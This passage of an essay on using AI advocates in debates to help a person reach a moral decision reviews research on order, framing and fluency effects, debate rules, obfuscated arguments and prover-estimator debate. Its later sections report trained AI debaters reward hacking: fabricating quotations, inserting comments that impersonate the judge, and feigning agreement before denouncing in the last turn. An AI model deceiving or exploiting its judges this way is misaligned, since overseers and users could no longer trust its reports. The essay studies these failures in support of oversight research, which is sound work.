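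Live discussion also has the advantage that the daughter can take part. In an experiment by Anthis and colleagues, 746 people helped divide a budget by discussing it directly with AI agents, having an agent represent them, or giving their views to a single AI system that decided alone. Most preferred to speak for themselves. On a scale where the single system scores 0 and direct discussion scores 100, being represented by an agent scored 68 for satisfaction and 82 for fairness. People also changed their views more when they joined the discussion themselves, which could mean that they learned more or that the agents had more opportunity to influence them.

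The two formats can be combined. The daughter could first read the four approved cases, each with one page of objections from people who reject it and a short reply from its defenders. She could then put any remaining questions to live advocates, who would have to keep to the approved cases. The advocates would compete only over what the texts had left unsettled, and she could compare anything new they said with what the defenders had signed.

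## Guarding against the effects of order, wording and ease of reading

Even if each position's defenders have approved the case for it, someone still has to decide which case the daughter reads first, how to word the options and how polished the writing should be. None of these choices gives her a reason to keep or break her promise, but any of them could change her verdict. Advocates trained with rewards for favorable verdicts could also learn to exploit these effects.

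### Which case comes first

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, showed moral scenarios in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. In one pair of scenarios, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes. Someone can save them by pushing a man to his death in the first scenario (Push), or by diverting the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person, in the second (Switch). People usually consider pushing worse, but those who judged Push first were more likely to rate the two actions the same, because they judged Switch more harshly. The order affected philosophers about as much as it affected the comparison groups.

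The philosophers later said whether they accepted the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving others. The doctrine would explain why pushing is worse than diverting the vehicle. Of those who had seen Switch first, 62% accepted it, compared with 46% of those who had seen Push first. If the arbitrary order of cases can change which principles people accept, it could also affect how they judge later cases.

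Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), then looked for ways to reduce the effect of order. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering each question, and were told to consider arguments for and against their first reaction and other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long as the rest, but order affected them just as much. Across all participants, 24% rated Push and Switch the same when Switch came first, compared with 45% when Push came first.

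Philosophers who knew the dilemma well, considered themselves experts on it or said they already had a stable opinion were also no less affected than other philosophers. Some participants saw Drop, in which pulling a lever drops the man through a trapdoor, instead of Push. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% gave the two actions they saw the same rating if Switch came first, and 56% did if it came second.

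The effect on principles did not replicate. This time, 59% of philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second. However, the choice of examples did influence their view of another principle. Those who had seen Drop were more likely than those who had seen Push to say that harming someone in a personal, face-to-face way is morally better than harming them less directly (32% against 22%). An advocate who chooses the examples may therefore have some influence over the principle a judge draws from them, even if their order doesn't matter.

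Seeing one case can reasonably change how we judge another, because the first may teach us something about the second. But this seems unlikely to explain such changes in specialists who already knew both cases.

**Opposing messages.** The daughter will hear opposing arguments about one case, rather than judging several similar cases in a row. For an ideal judge, the order of the evidence would not matter. Suppose that *O* is the odds she gives a claim at the start, and that *r*₁ and *r*₂ are how many times likelier each piece of evidence would be if the claim were true. If the two pieces are independent, the odds afterwards are

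*O* × *r*₁ × *r*₂,

which is the same whichever piece comes first.

Real people are sometimes influenced more by the first message they hear (a *primacy effect*) and sometimes more by the last (a *recency effect*). Timing explains part of the difference. LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects* describes an experiment in which Miller and Campbell rearranged the transcript of a trial about a faulty vaporizer so that each side's material formed a single block. Neither side gained from its position when people heard the blocks back to back and gave a verdict immediately. The first side had the advantage when people heard the blocks back to back but decided a week later. The second side had the advantage when people heard the blocks a week apart and decided immediately after the second.

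*Primacy/Recency Effects* links these results to memory. The first of two messages can interfere with learning the second when they come close together, but when they are far apart, people have partly forgotten the first by the time they decide. The daughter should therefore read all the cases in one sitting and, if she then wants a week to think, reread them all before deciding.

It also matters when she gives her opinion. Qiao and Lagnado, in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (2025), gave 159 people four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. The case was loosely based on that of Sally Clark, a British mother whose murder convictions a court overturned in 2003. Some participants estimated the probability of guilt after every piece of evidence. Their final estimates averaged 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did. Others gave an estimate only after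 each side's complete case, and the order made no significant difference to their final estimates.

One explanation is that people who judge step by step adjust their latest opinion each time, and evidence can shift that opinion further when the other side has just pushed it a long way. People who see a complete case may instead fit the evidence into a story, where its order matters less. In a second experiment, 93 people judged the first side's evidence piece by piece and the second side's all at once. The estimates were 61% with the prosecution last and 55% with the defence last, but the difference was not significant. Both experiments were too small to reliably detect a modest effect.

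Judging a whole case at once has a drawback too. Qiao and Lagnado also asked participants how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if she were innocent, and used the answers to calculate what each person should have concluded. In the first experiment, people who judged complete cases and heard the defence last put the probability of guilt at 50% on average, although their own answers implied 63%. Those who judged step by step stayed closer to what their answers implied. So people can reach a verdict that is unaffected by order and still give some of the evidence too much or too little weight.

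A single question asked between two opposing texts can create an order effect. *Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* (2026) reports three experiments with 1,124 people who believed in homeopathy. They read about individual studies that supported it and about the scientific consensus that it works no better than a placebo. In the first two experiments, they rated the trustworthiness of research on homeopathy between the two texts. Those who read the supportive studies first gave higher ratings and were then more likely to accept that homeopathy doesn't work, because it would have been awkward to dismiss research they had just called trustworthy. In the third experiment, the order effect disappeared when participants didn't rate the research between the texts.

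The simplest precaution is to ask the daughter for only one verdict, at the end. In some debate experiments, the judge states a probability after every round. This can be useful for research, but it may give the last speaker an advantage.

**What random order can do.** Organisers can also toss a coin for each judge to decide which case comes first. With many judges, each side then comes last about half the time, so neither has an overall advantage. If half of a large group judged the Clark case step by step in each order, their average estimate would be about 58%, midway between 67% and 48%. Averaging removes the bias from the group's result, but each judge's verdict would still be influenced by the order in which they heard the evidence.

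The daughter is one person, so a coin toss is fair to the advocates but doesn't protect her. Unlike an AI judge, she can't forget the cases and start again, but she could read them in the opposite order a week later. If her verdict changed, she would have reason to think it depended on the order, although she might also have thought of something new. Her brother could read them in the opposite order from the start, and the two could compare conclusions.

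When AI debaters took turns, the second speaker usually had the advantage. Carro and colleagues could not correct for this by showing the speeches in reverse order, because the replies would no longer have made sense. If both advocates write each round simultaneously, without seeing what the other is writing, neither gets an extra chance to reply and organisers can show either speech first. But the judge still has to read one speech first, even if they are side by side. Each advocate also has to wait a round to answer the other, and neither can answer the other's final speech.

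### Equivalent words, different verdicts

A *framing effect* occurs when two descriptions of the same options lead to different judgements. The best-known example is a problem that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. A disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts, and there are two programmes to choose from. One group of participants read these descriptions:

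- Programme A will save 200 people.
- Programme B has a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody.

Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths:

- Under programme C, 400 people will die.
- Under programme D, there is a 1/3 chance that nobody will die and a 2/3 chance that all 600 will.

A and C are the same programme, since saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die. B and D are also the same. Yet 72% of the first group chose A and only 22% of the second chose C. People tend to prefer the safe option when thinking about lives saved, and to gamble when thinking about lives lost.

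McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, combined 146 experiments of this general kind, with 49,564 participants. In experiments where each person saw only one wording, the wording changed moral judgements by an average of 0.50 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 69th percentile. Journals are more likely to publish large effects than small ones, and adjusting for this reduced the average to 0.22, enough to move someone from the middle to about the 59th percentile. The effect was not significantly smaller when no lives were at stake, so it could well matter in a decision about a care home.

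Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and other people. In one scenario, Carl sees a shark swimming towards five swimmers. He can draw it away by making loud noises, but it will then kill a fisherman. Participants said how far they agreed that Carl should make the noises, "which will result in" either the five being saved or the fisherman being killed. The ending they read significantly affected the other participants' answers but not the philosophers'. In a version of the disease problem, framing affected both groups. Wiegmann later acknowledged that the shark result would not be significant after correcting for the number of tests, so the philosophers' apparent advantage is uncertain.

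A reader of the study questioned whether the shark effect was simply a bias. People who act intending to kill usually do something wrong, and the word "killed" may suggest that intention. Wiegmann agreed that people may be using a good rule of thumb in a case where it doesn't apply. The same could happen with the daughter's decision. If an advocate says that moving her father to the care home is "abandoning" him, the word may remind her of something that would matter if it were true. An opponent can then ask whether she would really be abandoning him, given that she would visit every day.

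The answers to the disease problem may also be less irrational than they look. The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that people take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. If so, the two descriptions are not equivalent, and it could be reasonable to answer them differently.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains their own results. Their participants judged two similar problems, one about a disease and one about a nuclear accident. One problem described the outcomes as lives saved and the other as deaths. This table shows how many chose the gamble, with the figures for the second problem calculated from the odds ratios in the study:

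| Wording | Chose the gamble when this wording came first | Chose the gamble when this wording came second |
|---|---|---|
| People "will die" | 82% | About 61% |
| People "will be saved" | 39% | About 59% |

By the second problem, the wording made almost no difference to the overall result. If Mandel were right, each wording should have had much the same effect whether it came first or second. Philosophers were again no better than the others at resisting the effect of wording. On the first problem, 79% of them gambled when the options were described in terms of deaths, and 32% when they were described in terms of lives saved.

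This is encouraging for debates in which the judge hears both wordings. But the similar totals don't show that people had learned to disregard the wording, because individual choices were not stable. Among those who saw "will die" first, the share who gambled fell from 82% to about 59% on the next problem, so at least 23 in every 100 switched, although the two problems had almost the same structure. They may have been partly trying to stay consistent with their first answer and partly responding to the new words, with the two influences happening to balance.

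### Does framing make moral judgement unreliable?

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has argued that framing effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to trust without further support. If someone approves of an action under one description and condemns it under an equivalent one, at least one of those judgements is mistaken, even if we can't tell which.

Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replied that it matters how often this happens. She counts order as well as wording as framing, and most of the studies she examined are about order. In one, a man lies about a defect in a car he is selling. When participants read about a lie to a stranger before a lie to a friend, 88% judged the lie to the friend to be worse, compared with 66% when the order was reversed. Demaree-Cotton infers that order determined the judgement of 22% of people and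 that the other 78% would have answered the same either way.

Across the significant effects Demaree-Cotton found, an average of about 80% of people would have given the same answer regardless of framing. Sinnott-Armstrong had said that a belief is unjustified if the probability of error is as high as 45%. Demaree-Cotton tentatively suggests that 80% is reliable enough for a moral intuition to count as justified until someone finds a reason to doubt it. She also expects most everyday judgements to be more stable, because the experiments mainly used strange dilemmas on which people have weak opinions, and research outside ethics suggests that framing has less effect on strongly held attitudes and on matters that involve people personally.

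McDonald and colleagues, who include Sinnott-Armstrong, reply that Demaree-Cotton left out many published studies and that the difference between two groups doesn't show how many individuals would change their minds. In the car example, the 22-point difference is what remains after subtracting the people who would change in one direction from those who would change in the other. If nobody would change in the less common direction, 22% would change in total. But up to 12% could, in which case 34% would change in the more common direction, making 46% in total and leaving only 54% with a stable view. Demaree-Cotton's 78% is therefore the highest share of stable views that the results allow.

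To find out how many people change their judgement, researchers have to show both versions to the same person. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this for four types of framing and concluded that the results strengthened the case that some moral judgements are unreliable.

*Reliable but not home free?* (Andow 2016) raises a different problem: framing can change how strong an intuition is without reversing it. This matters when a judge has to weigh one consideration against another. The daughter may believe under every description that breaking a promise is bad, but one description may make it seem a little worse, which could change a close decision.

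An advocate can use many frames in one speech. Demaree-Cotton considers what would happen if several acted at once. If each had an independent 20% chance of determining a judgement, the chance that none of three frames did so would be 0.8³, or about 51%. She notes that nobody had tested whether frames combine in this way.

Her estimate is probably too optimistic for designing debates, even if it is right about moral intuitions in general, because people are likely to debate the ambiguous questions on which their opinions are weakest. The researchers also wrote only one or two wordings for each experiment, whereas an AI advocate could test thousands and keep the one that sways judges most. The daughter's close involvement should help protect a settled view, but she doesn't have one.

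**Using several wordings.** When a description involves a proportion, the organisers can give both parts of it. Instead of letting one advocate say that 70% of residents settle within six months and the other say that 30% don't, they can write, "Of every ten residents, seven settle within six months and three do not." The judge then doesn't have to work out the missing figure, though she may still give more weight to whichever figure comes first.

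Equivalent wordings are harder to find for descriptions without numbers. "Moving him into a care home" and "letting strangers look after him" may refer to the same event, but the second draws attention to something he feared. Showing both wordings makes it less likely that either one will determine the daughter's decision without her noticing. She still has to judge how much it matters that the nurses are strangers, and seeing both wordings doesn't protect her from a third that nobody thought to include.

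### Ease of reading

Psychologists use *fluency* to mean how easily someone takes in information. A clear typeface, simple sentences and familiar phrases increase fluency, and people can mistake that ease for a sign that the information is true. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) describes work by Fazio and others in which repeated exposure also made people more receptive to a claim, even if they had relevant knowledge. Fazio and colleagues explained this with a model in which fluency dominates, so people may rely on the feeling of ease without using what they know.

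Repetition is a particular problem in debates because advocates have to repeat a claim to refute it. If one advocate says that people with dementia soon forget their old homes, the other may quote the claim, deny it and return to it in the final speech. The daughter has then read it four times, three of them in speeches against it. It would be safer for the opponent to begin with the correction and mention the error once.

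There is less evidence about moral verdicts. In 2009, the psychologists Simon Laham, Adam Alter and Geoffrey Goodwin reported that people judged wrongdoing less harshly when the description was unexpectedly easy to read. It would be unwise to rely heavily on this result, because a related finding has not held up. Early research suggested that people reason more carefully when a typeface is hard to read, but the benefit disappeared when researchers pooled many later experiments on mathematical puzzles. Organisers would probably gain nothing by printing the cases in a typeface that is hard to read.

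Experiments with AI debaters and with ChatGPT's moral advice also suggest that an advocate can make an argument read more clearly, and even seem better, without changing the verdict.

If the same AI system writes every case, none should be much easier to read than the others. This is better than a contest between a professional writer and a nervous amateur. But if ease of reading makes claims more believable, it will do so on both sides, and the daughter could become too confident in all of the claims.

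Polishing both cases equally can still make them look closer than they are. Suppose that, if both cases were in rough notes, she would think the main claim for the care home 80% likely to be true and the main claim against it 20% likely. Suppose also that polished writing doubles the odds she gives each claim. The odds of the first rise from 4:1 to 8:1, or 89%, and the odds of the second rise from 1:4 to 1:2, or 33%. The weaker claim gains 13 percentage points and the stronger one only 9, so she takes a doubtful claim more seriously than she should.

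Polished writing can also hide weak reasoning. When people write their own arguments, a vague or tangled passage sometimes shows that they haven't worked out how their reasons support the conclusion. An AI system can cover the same gap with a smooth transition. The opponent may point out the gap, but if both cases have such gaps, the daughter may mistake two fluent arguments for strong ones. This risk is plausible, but no experiment has yet measured the effect in a moral debate between AI advocates.

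**Equal length.** A word limit stops one side from seeming stronger merely because it says more. Judges in one of the early debate experiments slightly favoured longer arguments, whether or not they were right. But an advocate can still fill its allowance with ten quick claims while its opponent explains one difficult idea. The limit may even hurt a position that takes longer to explain. A reader who is used to weighing harms against benefits needs little help to follow the case for the care home, but may need several paragraphs to see why a promise could rule out an option. The organisers could explain unfamiliar ideas separately, outside the word limit, and let each side check the explanation.

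**Neutral restatement.** A writer with no side could also restate both cases in the same plain style. The writer would list each claim once with its evidence and replace loaded words with descriptions that both advocates accept. For example, "She would be abandoning him to strangers" might become "He would live with people he does not know, and she would visit every day." This removes most differences in tone, polish and repetition, and makes it easier to see where a reason is missing.

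The restatement still has to put one case first, so the organisers should prepare it in both orders. Whoever writes it also has a good deal of influence. If an AI system writes it, the system may drop a consideration it rates as unimportant or make a principled objection sound like a personal preference, and there would be no rival version to reveal the mistake. People who hold each position should therefore check the restatement against the original case before the daughter sees it.

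A plain style can also remove relevant details. If her father panics in unfamiliar rooms, "He experiences distress during transitions" is less emotional than describing his panic, but it tells the daughter less about what he would go through. The writer should keep such details when they are accurate and bear on the decision, and treat her exhaustion the same way. The restatement will probably still be fluent AI prose, so it may reduce the differences between the two cases without making her less confident in either.

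## Setting debate rules that favour reasons over rhetoric

Restating both cases in plain prose takes out the loaded words, but a plain sentence can still be false, evasive or beside the point. Debate rules are meant to keep debaters from benefiting from such sentences. Few experiments have compared the same debates with and without a particular rule. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who adopted a rule after watching debaters exploit its absence.

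### What advocates may say and know

Software that checks quotations stops an advocate from inventing evidence, such as a letter in which the father begs never to see a nurse. It should also check what advocates quote from each other. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained AI systems to argue about mathematics problems before a weaker AI judge. When they weakened the judge further, the critic routinely fabricated quotations and easily swayed the judge, even though the judge had the real text. Checking takes little effort, but an advocate can still mislead by quoting selectively. The experiments with hidden stories used checked quotations but did not measure how much the checking helped.

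An accuracy requirement covers claims made without a quotation. When researchers told GPT-4o to use only truthful arguments, it lost most of its ability to promote conspiracy theories but could still argue against them almost as persuasively. Training can undo such an instruction. Kenton and colleagues told one version of their critic to confirm correct solutions and never mislead the judge, but they rewarded it whenever the judge rejected a solution. It ended up nitpicking just like a critic told to present the strongest evidence against the solution. Designers who train advocates therefore have to penalise falsehoods, which requires someone to decide what is false. A fact-checker can do this for a claim about nursing ratios, but one who ruled on "a good daughter would never do this" would be deciding the moral question under debate.

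Limiting what advocates know about the judge makes it harder for them to exploit her weak points. Carro and colleagues asked judges what they believed before debates on unfamiliar science, but kept the answers from the debaters. They did not test how debaters would have used them. The advocates still need to know about the daughter's health and her promise, but she could give both the same written facts and leave out which way she leans and what she feels guilty about. The advocates may still guess both from her questions.

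### Making advocates answer each other

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates they ran with human debaters at OpenAI in late 2019. The questions were physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a clearly worse one. When the debaters could write whatever they liked, even very capable judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably find the right answer. A dishonest debater in trouble would pretend not to understand a question, ask one of their own, and return to the most compelling part of their case.

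Requiring debaters to answer each main point blocks this evasion. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, required AI debaters to quote an opponent's exact claim before rebutting it, and had AI judges track unanswered arguments. They applied the rule to every debate, so they could not measure its effect. An advocate can exploit such a rule by making twenty weak points and then complaining that the other side answered only twelve. Capping the number of points helps; Barnes and colleagues allowed only two to four claims per round.

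The dispute also narrows from round to round. Each debater makes a short argument and objects to parts of the other's, and the other debater concedes or challenges each objection. One challenged objection becomes the whole subject of the next round, and the rounds continue until the dispute is small enough for the judge to settle. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate, so a debater who makes a false claim risks losing the whole debate over it.

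Narrowing can miss arguments that mislead even though every claim in them is true. The advocate for the promise might say that strangers frighten the father and that every nurse in the care home is a stranger to him. The other advocate can accept both claims and still object that the nurses won't be strangers for long. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) therefore lets a debater challenge whether the claims together support the answer.

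Short exchanges also leave more room for ambiguity. Suppose the advocate for the promise argues that moving the father would be abandoning him, and that abandoning him would be wrong. If "abandoning" means no longer living with him, the first claim is true but the second is doubtful. If it means leaving him without care or company, the second is true but the first is false. The advocate can switch meanings depending on which claim the opponent challenges.

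Cross-examination makes the switch harder. The opponent questions a copy of the advocate saved when it made the claim, so the copy has no information about where the attack will come. If the copy answers consistently, the opponent attacks whichever claim that answer makes false. If its answers vary, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction. In the idealised version of debate, this extends what a limited judge can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions take exponentially long to check. Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several practical examples but report no controlled comparison. Their rules let the questioner ask a question about ten times and choose which answer to show. This could make an advocate look dishonest when only its wording varies, so the daughter should be able to see every answer.

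### Rewarding concessions

A debate reaches the real disagreement sooner if advocates give up points they can't defend. Rewarding advocates for winning the verdict discourages such concessions. In the mathematics debates, the critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because conceding gave the reward to its opponent. Kenton and colleagues tried allowing draws in preliminary experiments, but this worked no better than having no critic.

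Barnes and Christiano suggest scoring debaters on the probabilities they state instead of on wins. Suppose a claim about the care home has a 98% chance of being true. An honest advocate says 98%, and a dishonest one says 99.99%. The dishonest advocate will look slightly more accurate 98% of the time, so counting wins favours it. A logarithmic score punishes false certainty more heavily. On average, the honest advocate finishes ahead by

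0.98 ln(0.98/0.9999) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.0001) ≈ 0.09.

The dishonest advocate loses more points in the rare cases where the claim is false than it gains in all the others. But this kind of scoring works only for claims that can be settled by evidence, such as an inspection report.

Overconfident advocates will also concede too rarely. Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 policy debates between ten models and had each model privately estimate its chance of winning after every speech. The average estimate rose from 73% after the opening speeches to 83% after the last ones, although the two sides' chances should add up to 100%. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished at 75% or higher. When models debated copies of themselves, their estimates rose from 64% to 75%. Even when the researchers told them that their chance was exactly 50%, their estimates rose from 50% to 57%. Human college debaters in an earlier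 study were also overconfident, putting their own chances at 65% on average. The models are old by now, and some may have been playing the part of a confident debater.

Suppose an advocate loses 3 marks for conceding a point and 10 for contesting it and losing. Conceding is better if the chance of winning the point is below 70%. An advocate with an even chance should therefore concede, but one that believes its chance is 83% will contest the point. Whoever sets the marks would have to allow for this.

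### Short falsehoods and long corrections

When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit, the critic made much longer statements and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, but they also stopped critics from explaining subtle errors properly. The researchers want a less restrictive solution.

Equal word limits can favour the wrong side when its claims take fewer words to state than to correct. Suppose an advocate opposing a man's move to a care home writes, "A third of new residents die within a year, so moving would shorten his life." The figure is right but the conclusion is false. The opponent has to explain that people usually enter a care home when they are already very ill, that many would have died just as soon at home, that the fair comparison is between equally ill people who moved and who stayed, and that this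 comparison shows no difference. The claim takes 15 words and the correction more than 40. With 100 words each, the first advocate can make six such claims and the opponent can correct two. If the rules also penalise unanswered points, the opponent loses marks for the other four.

Limiting the number of claims works better here than limiting words alone. The rules could also allow more words for a correction than for a claim, though a long-winded critic would then regain its advantage. Barnes and colleagues instead made lying riskier by telling judges to assume that one debater was perfectly honest, so a debater caught in a single lie should lose. This is a useful deterrent against false factual claims, but two advocates can defend opposite moral positions without either lying.

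### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

An *obfuscated argument* is a long argument containing a flaw that neither the judge nor the opposing advocate can locate. One simple example uses a huge number that is the product of two secret primes. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that the number is not prime, but neither can find its factors. The dishonest debater says that the number is prime. As support, the debater divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor.

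Exactly one of these ten claims is false. The honest debater knows this but can't tell which one, and has a 1 in 10 chance of guessing it. If the dishonest debater divides the chosen range into ten again, and then once more, the chance of guessing right all three times is 1 in 1,000, so the judge will almost always end up examining a true claim.

Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this particular argument. But they could also construct obfuscated arguments that looked like honest ones for all the physics questions they were studying. To do this, a debater picks a related claim that has about a 50% chance of being true even if the debater's answer is wrong. The debater argues that the claim is true and that it supports the answer, then defends both steps in the same way. After enough repetitions, the error could be almost anywhere in the argument.

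Honest arguments can be as long as obfuscated ones. One about icebergs had more than 20 steps and was still far from complete. If a judge is 99% sure of each of 30 independent steps, she should be only 0.99³⁰ ≈ 74% sure that they all hold. If she is 95% sure of each, she should be only 21% sure. Barnes and Christiano had no way for her to tell a sound argument of this kind from an obfuscated one without checking many steps.

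### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose that the opponent should no longer have to find the flaw. One AI system, the *prover*, argues for an answer. The other, the *estimator*, only states probabilities:

1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator says how likely "yes" is to be correct. The more probability the estimator gives to the prover's answer, the more the prover can expect to earn.
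2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few subclaims that would settle it.
3. The estimator states probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. If these new probabilities don't fit the earlier one, the prover gains if it named the direction of the error correctly and loses if it named the wrong direction.
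5. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.
6. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the estimator's new probabilities. Rewards increase from round to round, so this judgement carries the most weight.

In the example of the secret primes, the estimator can say that each range has a 90% chance of containing no factor, and that exactly one of the ten contains one. It thereby gives the whole argument no chance of being right, without knowing where the flaw is. Suppose the prover picks a range at random and says that 90% is too low. It gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so its average gain is

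0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

The prover gains nothing by hiding a flaw that it can't find either.

However, an estimator can also cast small doubts on every step of a correct argument, so an honest prover is sure of winning only if its argument is *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε. Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works. If a quarter of those studies were flawed, the majority would disappear, so ρ is 4. An argument with ten steps that must all hold has a ρ of 10, because doubts of 5% about each step could add up to 50%. The protocol rejects a true claim if all the arguments for it are fragile, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the safer mistake. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem that came from the first version's definition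 of stability.

Barnes praised the formal work in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem. There is little practical evidence. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained models with one to eight billion parameters to play both roles on reading questions. The estimator's probabilities did not reliably improve, and the prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives and how models learn. A simpler explanation is that the models were too small for the task. Because they never learned to play the game properly, the experiment could not show whether the game's rules prevent obfuscation.

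### Whether a moral argument breaks into steps

These procedures assume that a large question can be broken into smaller ones that a judge can settle. This is true of the argument about the three worlds of digital minds, but only partly true of the daughter's question. Even if a judge settled what her father feared and what the nurses could provide, the daughter would still have to weigh loyalty against her health.

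A small moral question may also have no fixed answer outside its context. Particularist philosophers think that a feature that counts in favour of one action can count against another. Giving someone pleasure is usually a reason to do something, but not if the pleasure comes from another person's humiliation. If particularists are right, the daughter can't decide in general whether hardship excuses a broken promise and then apply the answer to her own case.

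Prover-estimator debate also treats the judge's answer in the last round as the truth. This is reasonable when the last question is which version of a software library a company uses, but less so when it is whether breaking a promise is worse than ruining your health, because the judge may answer that differently tomorrow.

A reader of *Debate update* doubted that comparing arguments step by step would work for the most divisive disputes. The reader argued that worldviews are nearly self-consistent, so mistaken beliefs come in sets and each can be used to defend the others. Someone might believe that only the person who received a promise can cancel it, that a man with severe dementia can no longer cancel anything, and that promises exist precisely for times of hardship. They could then answer an objection to any one of these beliefs by citing the other two. Another reader pointed out that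 people with the opposite worldview could say the same about their critics.

Narrowing can still show the daughter where two moral views disagree, but it is a poor way to decide between them, because the winner of one small round would win the whole debate regardless of other considerations. She could have the advocates narrow the dispute to find the step they disagree about, and then return to the full question. She should also be free to reject a conclusion even if nobody can find a flaw in the argument for it. If a 30-step argument recommends something she is almost certain is wrong, she can reasonably suspect a flaw that nobody has found.

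### What training does to advocates

Debate rules that work on advocates that only follow instructions may fail on advocates whose training rewards winning. Such training can lead to *judge hacking*, where an advocate wins by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained models on mathematics problems with no opponent, using a model's own verdicts as the reward. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%.

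Kenton and colleagues tested whether an opponent helps, using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge's verdicts serve as the reward. A model playing "Alice" solved a competition mathematics problem, and the same model playing "Bob" criticised the solution. A weaker judge, which did not learn during training, then voted eight times on whether the answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes for its answer, and Bob's was the remainder. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

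When Alice trained without Bob, it learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 60% of the way through training, it did this in almost every solution. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, and the judge's verdicts remained reliable for much longer. Training on the real answers reached 77.3%, so adding a critic closed

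(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. Neither role had an assigned answer to defend, unlike the debaters in some earlier training experiments. Alice chose its own answer, and Bob could in principle agree with it. But Bob earned more when the judge rejected the answer, so it learned to argue against almost everything.

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update*, trained a proposer and a critic in a similar way. With a weak judge, the proposer became more accurate than one trained without a critic. But the critic learned to condemn every proposal in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers. In the longer version, the critic first said a proposal seemed correct, then denounced it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. These results come from a single training run of each version.

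| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the critic earns most for | Getting the solution rejected | Getting the solution rejected |
| Length of a critique | At most 50, 100 or 150 words | Up to 768 tokens, or several hundred words |
| Who speaks last | The critic in the main version | The critic |
| Problems | Hard enough to leave room for improvement | Mostly within the model's ability already |
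| Weak judge | Solved about 66% of the problems itself | A much smaller model than the debaters |

The critics had the same incentive in both studies, and in the main versions both had the last word, so neither feature explains the different results. The word limit is the most likely explanation, because Kenton and colleagues also saw the critic take over when they left it out. The difficulty of the problems may also matter, since a critic rewarded for rejections has few real mistakes to find if most solutions are already correct. No experiment has changed these features one at a time.

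Accuracy rose while the judge got worse, which is possible because training compares a proposer's attempts at a problem with one another. If a judge accepts 30% of correct proposals and 10% of wrong ones, correct proposals still earn more on average, so the proposer learns to produce them even though the judge rejects 70% of them.

This is acceptable if a developer only wants a better proposer. In a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say they keep only Alice's first answer after training. They compare Bob to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible, and accept that Bob may lie. But the daughter reads the critic's arguments herself and gives a single verdict, so a critic that fools her has failed even if it has improved the other advocate.

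Giving the criticised side a reply seems to help. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, adding a rebuttal kept its verdicts more reliable, although Alice then began using capital letters and accusations too. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, found something similar on ten programming questions without training the models. Selecting the most convincing of up to 20 solutions made accuracy worse when the judge saw only the solution. Adding a critic removed this effect, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. Also selecting the most convincing criticisms made no significant difference. This suggests that the daughter's advocates may not need to be trained to win. Kenton and colleagues did find that critics that never learned were no help during training, but those critics had to keep up with an opponent that was still improving,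 which advocates in a single debate do not.

None of these studies used moral questions. Kenton and colleagues expect that a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from flattering or plausible arguments when a question has no objective answer.

### Emotional appeals

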